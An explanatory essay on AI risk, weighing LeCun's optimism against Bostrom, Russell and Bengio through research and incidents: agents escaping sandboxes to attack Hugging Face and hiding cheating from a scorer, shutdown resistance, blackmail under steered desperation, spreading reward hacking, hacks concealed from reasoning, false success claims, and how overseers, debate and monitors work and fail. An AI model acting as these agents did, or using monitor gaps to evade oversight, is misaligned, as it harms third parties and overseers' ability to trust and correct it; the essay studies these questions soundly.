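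Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that the whole group could use. The agents tried many times to hide their cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. The investigation did not cover the months before the attack or check OpenAI's own report.

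Some of the agents' behavior looks like instrumental convergence. According to OpenAI, some of them stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and passwords in case they proved useful to the group later. Nobody had given them a goal of gaining power, and they had no evolved desire for it.

The agents' behavior fits Bostrom's prediction of self-preservation less well. They recruited "sacrificial" members, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. Bostrom had allowed for this exception in agents that can copy themselves, but a survival instinct like an animal's would have pushed them to keep running.

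The agents also disagreed with each other. Some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. One stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Others called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the activity came from a single model, so these differences show that neither the model nor the task determined what an agent would do.

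### Were they doing what they had been asked to do?

LeCun was not alarmed, and told Forlini (2026) in the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and thought such incidents were "totally preventable".

A few days earlier, Hinton had said of present AI systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He fears that such a system could derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people. LeCun describes the machines in almost the same way but finds that description reassuring.

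Whether LeCun's remark is true depends on what "asked" covers. OpenAI asked the agents to solve the tasks, and they were trying to get credit for solving them. But OpenAI had also put them in sandboxes to keep them off the internet, and nobody asked them to attack another company. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". If LeCun means that the agents pursued the stated goal and ignored everything else their makers wanted, he is restating Russell's point about King Midas, and the remark gives no reason to worry less. If he means that the agents did what OpenAI wanted, he is wrong, and some of the agents had noticed that they were acting against OpenAI's wishes.

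His view on prevention is better supported. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT. Carelessness elsewhere also helped the agents. Fortune (2026) reported that they launched part of the attack from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

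If one run in 50 went wrong without the safeguards, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in 5,000, and a company that ran a million such tasks a day would see 200 failures daily.

The incident also weakens LeCun's 2019 argument that nobody would build a car without brakes. OpenAI had safeguards but disabled some of them for a test. It had checked the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. One of its teams had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May, and the people who dealt with the first security problem in July did not realise what this meant. So the break-in was probably preventable, as LeCun says, but a leading company with many capable engineers did not prevent it.

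The agents harmed a company that had done nothing to them, on the chance that it held something useful. This required no hatred, just as the engineer in Hawking's example floods the anthill without hating ants. The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data and passwords, but OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and both companies eventually stopped them. The case supports the claim that AI can act against people without ill will, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI could do so on a scale that threatens everyone.

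### Ill will learned from bad code

A different experiment produced something much closer to hostility. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which someone asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The examples contain nothing about people, politics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to people who had asked for harmless help.

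The same paper reports that training on identical code did not have this effect when the person in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. From the original examples, the model had apparently learned from the assistant's willingness to harm a user who trusted it, and not just from the code.

This fits the idea that a model picks up a whole character from a narrow habit. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with morally dubious characters in its training text, and called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to bring it back to normal.

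The finding counts against the view that only evolution can produce hostile behaviour. These models produced answers saying that people deserved to be enslaved, although the models had not evolved and their trainers had not intended that result. But about four in five answers were not misaligned, even on questions the researchers had picked, and a few hundred examples could reverse the effect. A person with a real grudge is usually more consistent and harder to dissuade. The experiment also mostly measured the models' answers, which may differ from how they would act.

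### Desperation without feeling

Emotions might affect how a model behaves even if it has no lasting grudge. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters with particular emotions, recording its internal activity, and extracting a pattern for each emotion. Each pattern also appeared in other situations where its emotion would be relevant.

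To test whether the patterns affected the model's behavior, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, an early version of the model became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. It also became more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made blackmail less likely. The patterns therefore help cause the model's behavior.

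Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that models form internal representations of emotions such as fear and anger because these help them predict what a frightened or angry character will do next. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, thinks the experiments could lead to a kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, but considers it debatable whether they can teach us anything about emotion in brains.

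Neither this study nor the one on insecure code could test whether a model feels anything. A pattern can represent desperation and change what a model does whether or not the model feels desperate.

However, the emotion study complicates Bostrom's picture of a cold calculator. Sonnet 4.5 acquired something that works a little like human emotions as a by-product of learning from text, whereas he thought this would take deliberate effort by engineers. Desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail, and a machine might become desperate on any task it can't finish, without disliking the people involved.

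### Does more training produce more power-seeking?

If power is useful for most goals, a model might seek it more as developers train it harder to achieve goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checked the model's answers, for example to mathematical problems, and rewarded the correct ones.

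Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of the saved copies the same 76 prompts, on matters such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and running extra copies of oneself. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. Some of the results were:

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
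| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting level. With only 76 prompts, each answer counts for 1.3 percentage points, so small changes between stages mean little. The overall fall is probably real, though, because between the first copy and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a result at least this favourable would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

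The peak in the middle is less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final model's answers but on only 55 per cent of those at step 200. A larger version of OLMo-3 also improved between the first and last of these stages, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but those results are preliminary.

This is evidence against a drive that grows whenever a machine gets better at reaching goals. But it concerns what fairly small models write in answer to a prompt. OpenAI found the opposite trend in a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. As that run went on, the agents more often probed beyond the limits of their tasks and communicated without permission. One likely reason for the difference is that a model given a mathematical problem can earn little reward except by solving it, while an agent with a computer can sometimes earn its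 reward by breaking the rules. If so, the effect of training depends on whether the tasks let a model gain by breaking the rules.

### What shutdown tests prove

People also often cite tests in which models avoid being switched off as evidence of a survival drive. Thorstad argued in June 2026 that these tests prove little, using the most comprehensive one as his example. In that test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to work through a list of mathematical problems. Partway through, they warned each model that it would be shut down when it next asked for a problem. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found ways to carry on 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

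Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

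Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed the remaining resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A machine with a survival instinct ought to have resisted most in that case.

Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the test, that it covered a single task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he denies that this gives much reason to expect a future system to resist while it is causing a catastrophe.

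His argument works well against the idea of a general survival drive, but confusing instructions can't explain everything. A month after he wrote, some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recorded that they were probably exceeding their permission, and continued anyway. Unlike the shutdown test, the attack did real harm, though nowhere near a catastrophe. It is also somewhat worrying that the three most capable models resisted shutdown so often before anyone clarified the instructions.

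### When a model suspects a test

One Anthropic test is closer to what went wrong in July. Anthropic puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where it can reach passwords or files it isn't supposed to use. Claude Mythos 5 used them in 39 per cent of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent, and its sister model Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

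The improvement supports LeCun's view that engineers can correct a machine's behaviour when they see it going wrong. It also shows again that a newer, more capable model need not be more dangerous. But the result is only as reliable as the test, and a rate of 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32.

The most serious objection to the test is that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test. Bostrom described this situation in his account of the treacherous turn.

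A simple sum shows how much suspicion could hide. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 had been just as suspicious in Anthropic's sandbox. If it misused the passwords or files at a rate *a* when it suspected a test and *b* when it did not, the published result requires that

$$0.96\,a + 0.04\,b = 0.031$$

If suspicion made no difference, the model misbehaved 3.1 per cent of the time whether or not it was suspicious. If it never misbehaved when suspicious, it misbehaved about 78 per cent of the time when it was not, which is twice the rate for Mythos 5. The two figures come from different tests, so this is not an estimate. But the low average alone is not enough to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well only when it is suspicious.

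*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. The gap suggests that suspecting a test can make a model much less likely to choose blackmail. Suspicion may not have caused the whole gap, however, since a model that is reasoning its way towards blackmail may also be more inclined to treat the story as real.

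However, AI systems do not always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and spent much of their effort thinking about how the scorer worked, but the company they damaged was real. A system that believes it is only being tested may see less reason to hold back, and if it is wrong about where the test ends, it will harm people outside the test.

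A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is. A sensible agent that finds a password in an odd place should wonder whether someone left it there on purpose. How often Mythos 5.2 has the same thought in ordinary work matters more than the 96 per cent. If it is just as wary there, its good behaviour should largely carry over, just as drivers keep to the limit along a whole road when they don't know where the cameras are. If it can tell real work from a test, it may behave well only in tests.

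## Could AI systems monitor and regulate other AI systems?

If good behaviour in a test doesn't show how a model behaves the rest of the time, someone has to monitor it while it works. People can't review everything that thousands of agents do in a day, so developers already leave much of the monitoring to AI overseers, which are AI systems that check, judge or restrain other AI systems. LeCun thinks such overseers are one reason not to fear an AI takeover, while Bengio, who does fear one, is trying to build a new kind of overseer.

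### Asking the machine what people meant

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a larger role for AI than monitoring, in which people describe how to find the right final goal and a superintelligence finds it. He doubted that people could write down a good goal themselves, partly because of loopholes and partly because people have so often been wrong about ethics. If the Romans had permanently fixed a machine's values, it would probably still be enforcing slavery. In a version Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, the machine works out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wish they were. It acts only where those wishes would broadly agree.

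People do this for each other on a small scale. If a man asks his neighbour to water the tomatoes while he is away and it rains all week, a good neighbour doesn't water them.

The proposal rules out the electrodes, since the sponsor would never have asked for them if he had thought about it. But it works only if the machine already has the goal of finding out what people want and acting on it.

The answer would also be hard to check. If the machine's answer was that people would, on reflection, want to abolish private property, nobody could easily tell whether this was an insight or a programming error. Bostrom considered having people review the machine's plans before it carried them out. But the reviewers would be much less intelligent than the machine and would probably need another machine to explain the plans.

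### Police for machines

In the 2019 Facebook exchange *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that a machine designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Zador imagined "protector robots" whose only aim would be to stop other robots from killing people, and that would be at least as well armed as those robots.

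Russell called this idea "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that the guard systems might have the wrong values too, and would have weapons. LeCun answered that he was thinking of police, not an army, with authority over AI systems but not people.

That would be a sensible rule, but getting the police machine to follow it is the alignment problem again. A machine with the power to shut down any other AI could also do great harm without touching a person, for example by shutting down the systems that run a hospital.

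LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones is too strong. A dedicated chess program easily beats a general language model, but general models now translate better than many programs built only for translation. A guard also has to specialise in something, and a machine with many abilities doesn't have to compete where the guard is best. A guard that is an expert on computer break-ins may be no use against a machine that persuades an employee to help it.

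Bengio also worried that a very intelligent AI might foil people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun replied that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set the objective for them, and compared these to part of a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator makes pictures, a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other.

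Bengio, who had helped invent this design, answered that learned critics tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator ends up producing one kind of picture that the discriminator accepts. Similarly, a student whose teacher gives high marks to long essays has an incentive to pad them. Bengio thought researchers might solve such problems, but he understood why people worried about relying on a solution that did not exist yet.

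### How an AI overseer works

In 2019 this was mostly speculation, but AI systems are now commonly used to oversee other AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces an AISI report that draws on 25 interviews with experts, and lists three jobs for oversight: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. To monitor models in use, developers typically have one leading AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning the second agent writes down while planning them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

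In a simple arrangement, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or sending an email.
2. The overseer reads the proposal, the agent's instructions and perhaps its written reasoning.
3. The overseer gives the action a score for how likely it is to be harmful or forbidden.
4. The system allows actions with low scores, blocks those with high scores and sends the doubtful ones to a person.
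5. The system keeps a record, so that people can investigate if something goes wrong.

Someone has to choose the scores at which the monitoring system blocks an action or alerts a person. A stricter setting catches more harm but also interrupts more harmless work.

Even a capable agent can be unreliable when reporting whether it succeeded, though asking it is easier than checking its work. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operated a computer on 361 tasks. The weaker agent completed 113 tasks and admitted failure 142 times. The stronger one completed 290 and never admitted failure, though 64 of its 331 claims of success were false.

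*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also lists three conditions for the overseer. It must be capable enough to recognise harmful behaviour, it must not collude with the model it is watching, and it must not be misled by plausible but biased reasoning. The last condition matters even when the agent is not trying to deceive anyone, because sincere but mistaken reasoning can still be convincing.

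### Judges and debaters

Developers also use AI overseers during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model answers a question, another grades the answer, and training adjusts the first model so that it earns higher grades. This is much cheaper than paying experts to do the grading, and it is most useful for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

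*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the weaknesses of AI judges that grade other models. Strong judges can agree with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers like their own. Approving a bad answer is a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one, which only withholds a reward, because approval teaches the model that the flaw is acceptable.

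In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed debate as a way to help a judge that knows less than the model it is judging. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker model or a person decides which is right. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not find the truth alone could still recognise it once the models had pointed out each other's mistakes.

Suppose one model calculates that 10,000 payments add up to £5 million, another disputes the total, and the judge has no time to add up the payments. The first model gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the second marks one as wrong. They split that half in two and repeat the process. After at most 14 rounds, only a single payment is in dispute, and the judge can look it up.

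*The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions the theoretical result behind this hope. If both sides argue perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that would probably take the judge far too long to solve alone. Real models do not argue perfectly, and many questions are harder to split into parts than a list of payments.

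Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and no opponent replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That requirement made consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, since few people would hire a consultant who had to follow it.

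Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison, in which each model argued only for what it had concluded. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tried, the critic raised the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

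The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its criticisms. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often after receiving the criticism. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single good criticism. This is encouraging for oversight that uses few resources, but five pairings are a small sample, and programs and logic puzzles have answers that researchers can verify.

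Debate may not help other judges, and may even make them less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people, especially those who had not been confident. In one setting, it also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent. The fall could be due to chance, since a difference that large would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if debate had no effect.

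### A predictor with no goals

Debaters and judges may have goals of their own, but Bengio wants an overseer that has none. He and his colleagues describe one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would form theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects its uncertainty. Unlike an agent, it would not choose actions to bring about some result. Similarly, a weather forecast gives the chance of rain without affecting whether it rains.

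Such a predictor could guard an agent that does have goals. Before the agent carries out an action *a*, the predictor estimates the probability that it will cause serious harm, and the system allows the action only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid a) < \tau$$

People choose the limit *τ*. If they set it at one in 100,000 and the agent takes a million actions that each carry close to that risk, they should expect about ten cases of serious harm. The limit would have to be far lower for irreversible harms.

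This answers Russell's objection more directly than LeCun's police machine does, because a predictor without goals has no reason to protect itself or disobey. But its predictions still have to be accurate for actions nobody has tried, and the agent it monitors may be very good at finding those. Its makers also have to train it without accidentally giving it goals. Someone could quite easily turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to make money and then carrying out the answer, so the proposal also depends on how the predictor's owners use it.

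### When the model outgrows its overseer

LeCun assumed that the guard would have as much computing power as the machine it guarded against. In practice the overseer is often a weaker model, because it is cheaper or because people trust older models more. And people who oversee a superintelligence will, by definition, be weaker than it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how much this matters, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. If an overseer has a rating of *G* at some task and its opponent has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

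$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent of equal Elo rating, about 9 per cent of the time if it is rated 400 points lower, and about 1 per cent if it is rated 800 points lower.

Specialisation can help because a model's rating at oversight can differ from its general ability. If special training gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent opponent, the overseer wins 91 per cent of the time. If the opponent then gains 400 points in general ability, and all of that helps it at the task, the overseer wins only half the time. If the opponent gains 800 points instead, the overseer wins 9 per cent of the time. LeCun is right that a specialist can beat a more intelligent generalist, but the specialist's advantage is fixed, so a generalist that keeps improving can overtake it.

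Engels and colleagues also studied a way of dividing a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, people trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed. For the specialist in the last example, facing a final opponent 400 points more intelligent, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
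|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Splitting the gap in two helps a little, but after that the extra chances to fail outweigh the smaller gaps.

To compare real models, the researchers had them play four games and estimated how often this kind of stepwise oversight would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
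|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate did best because greater intelligence made judges better at judging but barely helped debaters mislead them. Engels and colleagues suggest that an overseer that specialises in this kind of work might stay effective even against extremely persuasive models, which gives LeCun some support. But when the task involved hidden faults in code, extra intelligence helped the attacker more than the overseer.

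These were simplified games between models that are now old, and playing an AI that escapes is very different from escaping, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts. They do show that success depends heavily on the task. Even the best success rate was close to 50%, which would be unacceptable for a safety-critical system such as an aircraft.

A weaker overseer can do much better if it can read the stronger model's reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking by reading its written reasoning. This was often far more effective than looking only at what the model did. An overseer can notice a plan to cheat in the written reasoning even if it could not have solved the problem itself.

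### What 95 per cent accuracy means

Even a good overseer makes mistakes, and these matter more as it checks more actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The overseer catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful actions, misses 5 and raises 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is genuine. A person who took five minutes over each would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, and would spend almost all of that time reviewing innocent actions. After dismissing a hundred false alarms, they may well dismiss the next one without reading it.

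The obvious remedy is a second overseer that can also raise the alarm. If each misses a harmful action with probability *m*, and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If *m* is 0.05 and the overseers' misses are uncorrelated, the chance that both miss something is 0.0025, and the expected number of misses falls from 5 to 0.25. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance is about 0.026 and the expected number falls only to about 2.6, because the second overseer misses slightly more than half of what the first one misses.

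| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 5 | 9,999 |
| Two, either can raise the alarm, no correlation | 0.25 | about 19,900 |
| Two, either can raise the alarm, correlation 0.5 | about 2.6 | about 14,900 |
| Two, both must agree, no correlation | 9.75 | about 100 |

If both overseers must agree before raising an alarm, false alarms nearly disappear but misses almost double. This arrangement may tempt a company that has too few staff to check the alarms.

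The errors of AI overseers are very likely to be at least partly correlated. Two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. Overseers that work in different ways, such as one that reads a system's reasoning and one that looks only at its actions, should help more than another copy of the same overseer.

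The sum also assumes that the overseer sees everything. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99 per cent of the ways in which a system can affect the world. The chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes its view is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a monitor misses 1 per cent of actions independently, the chance that it misses at least one passes 50 per cent after 69 actions and 99 per cent after about 460. Most of the missed actions would be harmless, so the paper is too quick to conclude that such a monitor is inadequate for agents. But a long job gives an agent many chances to come across a gap, and once it has found one, it can use it again, so the misses are no longer independent.

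### When a penalty hides the problem

Developers could use an overseer to train a model, penalising it whenever its reasoning mentioned a forbidden shortcut. The model would learn not to take the shortcut, but it might learn other things too. Google discovered this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

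Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

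If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why it came to mention a smaller share of them. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

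The result is close to what Bengio described in 2019. The training procedure rewarded the model for satisfying a critic, and the critic checked the wrong thing. Training favoured any reasoning that avoided the penalty, including reasoning that left out the shortcut, so the model needed no intention to deceive. Developers can use an overseer's findings to investigate a fault, but if they train the model directly against the overseer, they may lose their best way of seeing it.

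### Models that need to write less down

Developers could lose some of this view of models' reasoning even if they all follow Google's rule, because more capable models need to write less of their reasoning down. AISI measured this with mathematical problems that models had to answer without written working. In the results, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only those that would take about six.

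Being able to do mathematics without writing out the steps doesn't necessarily mean a model could plan a crime that way. It would probably still need notes for a long job involving many files and several days of work. But models could now do more than before without leaving a trace in their written reasoning.

AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, although doing it over tens of thousands of words was still difficult. AISI gave no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

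*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical paper behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give models more control over what they write. They call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but think the two together show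 that monitoring will get harder. OpenAI relies on such monitoring when it argues that its models are safe, so it has little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

These changes weaken the most hopeful result about weak overseers, which is that GPT-4o could monitor a stronger model because that model wrote down what it was doing. If later models write down less, their overseers will have to judge them more by their actions, which is harder for a weak overseer.

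### Cheating that spreads

Many agents now work in teams, and an overseer that checks each piece of work may miss what the agents learn from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. The only way to pass it was to cheat, which the instructions forbade.

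In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 per cent cheated. The automatic test was a simple overseer, and its approval of one bad answer was effectively a signal to the other agents that cheating was allowed. A single sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the tests had a similar effect. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, though none had seen anyone cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had neither read the sentence nor seen any teammate's work.

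Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, about a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the shared record (59 of 172) went on to cheat themselves, although the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. One explanation is that the record still showed them a method that worked on the faulty test.

This suggests that an overseer should hide a rejected cheat from the other agents as well as reject it. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then still cheated after reading a warning.

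The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not inevitably spread, though Vaid tested only one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed methods to each other on their message board, which suggests that something similar can happen outside such experiments.

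### Everyone's job and nobody's

AI teams can also fail when no agent cheats. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a reaction to infection that was fatal in this exercise if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and sending the other 73 patients home at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

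The agents therefore had to choose between lives and money. A team with one manager and eight programmers generally chose worse than a single agent running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so a model's capability did not predict how well a team would do.

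Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists see when everyone in a crowd assumes that someone else has called an ambulance. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they noticed that the program would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each kept to its own part of the job, which is usually what a user wants.

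LeCun proposes adding machines to check other machines, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that extra checking did not reliably help. They had agents review each other's work, gave each programmer its own reviewer, and told reviewers to look for dangers to the whole system. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat only partly improved results in some models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole program and put one agent in charge of meeting those requirements, with permission to change any agent's work. This brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent. An overseer evidently needs a clear responsibility and the authority to act on it. That makes LeCun's comparison with the police more convincing than it first seemed, but it also makes Russell's worry more serious, because an overseer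 that can change everything can do more damage if it is misaligned.

### Could regulators use AI overseers?

*The Two Boundaries* argues that a monitor that only observes can report a violation but not prevent it. To regulate an AI system, the overseer or the people who run the overseer must be able to block the system's actions. A government would also need legal powers over the company that owns the system.

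Governments have begun with monitoring. AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its own tests of AI models. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases.

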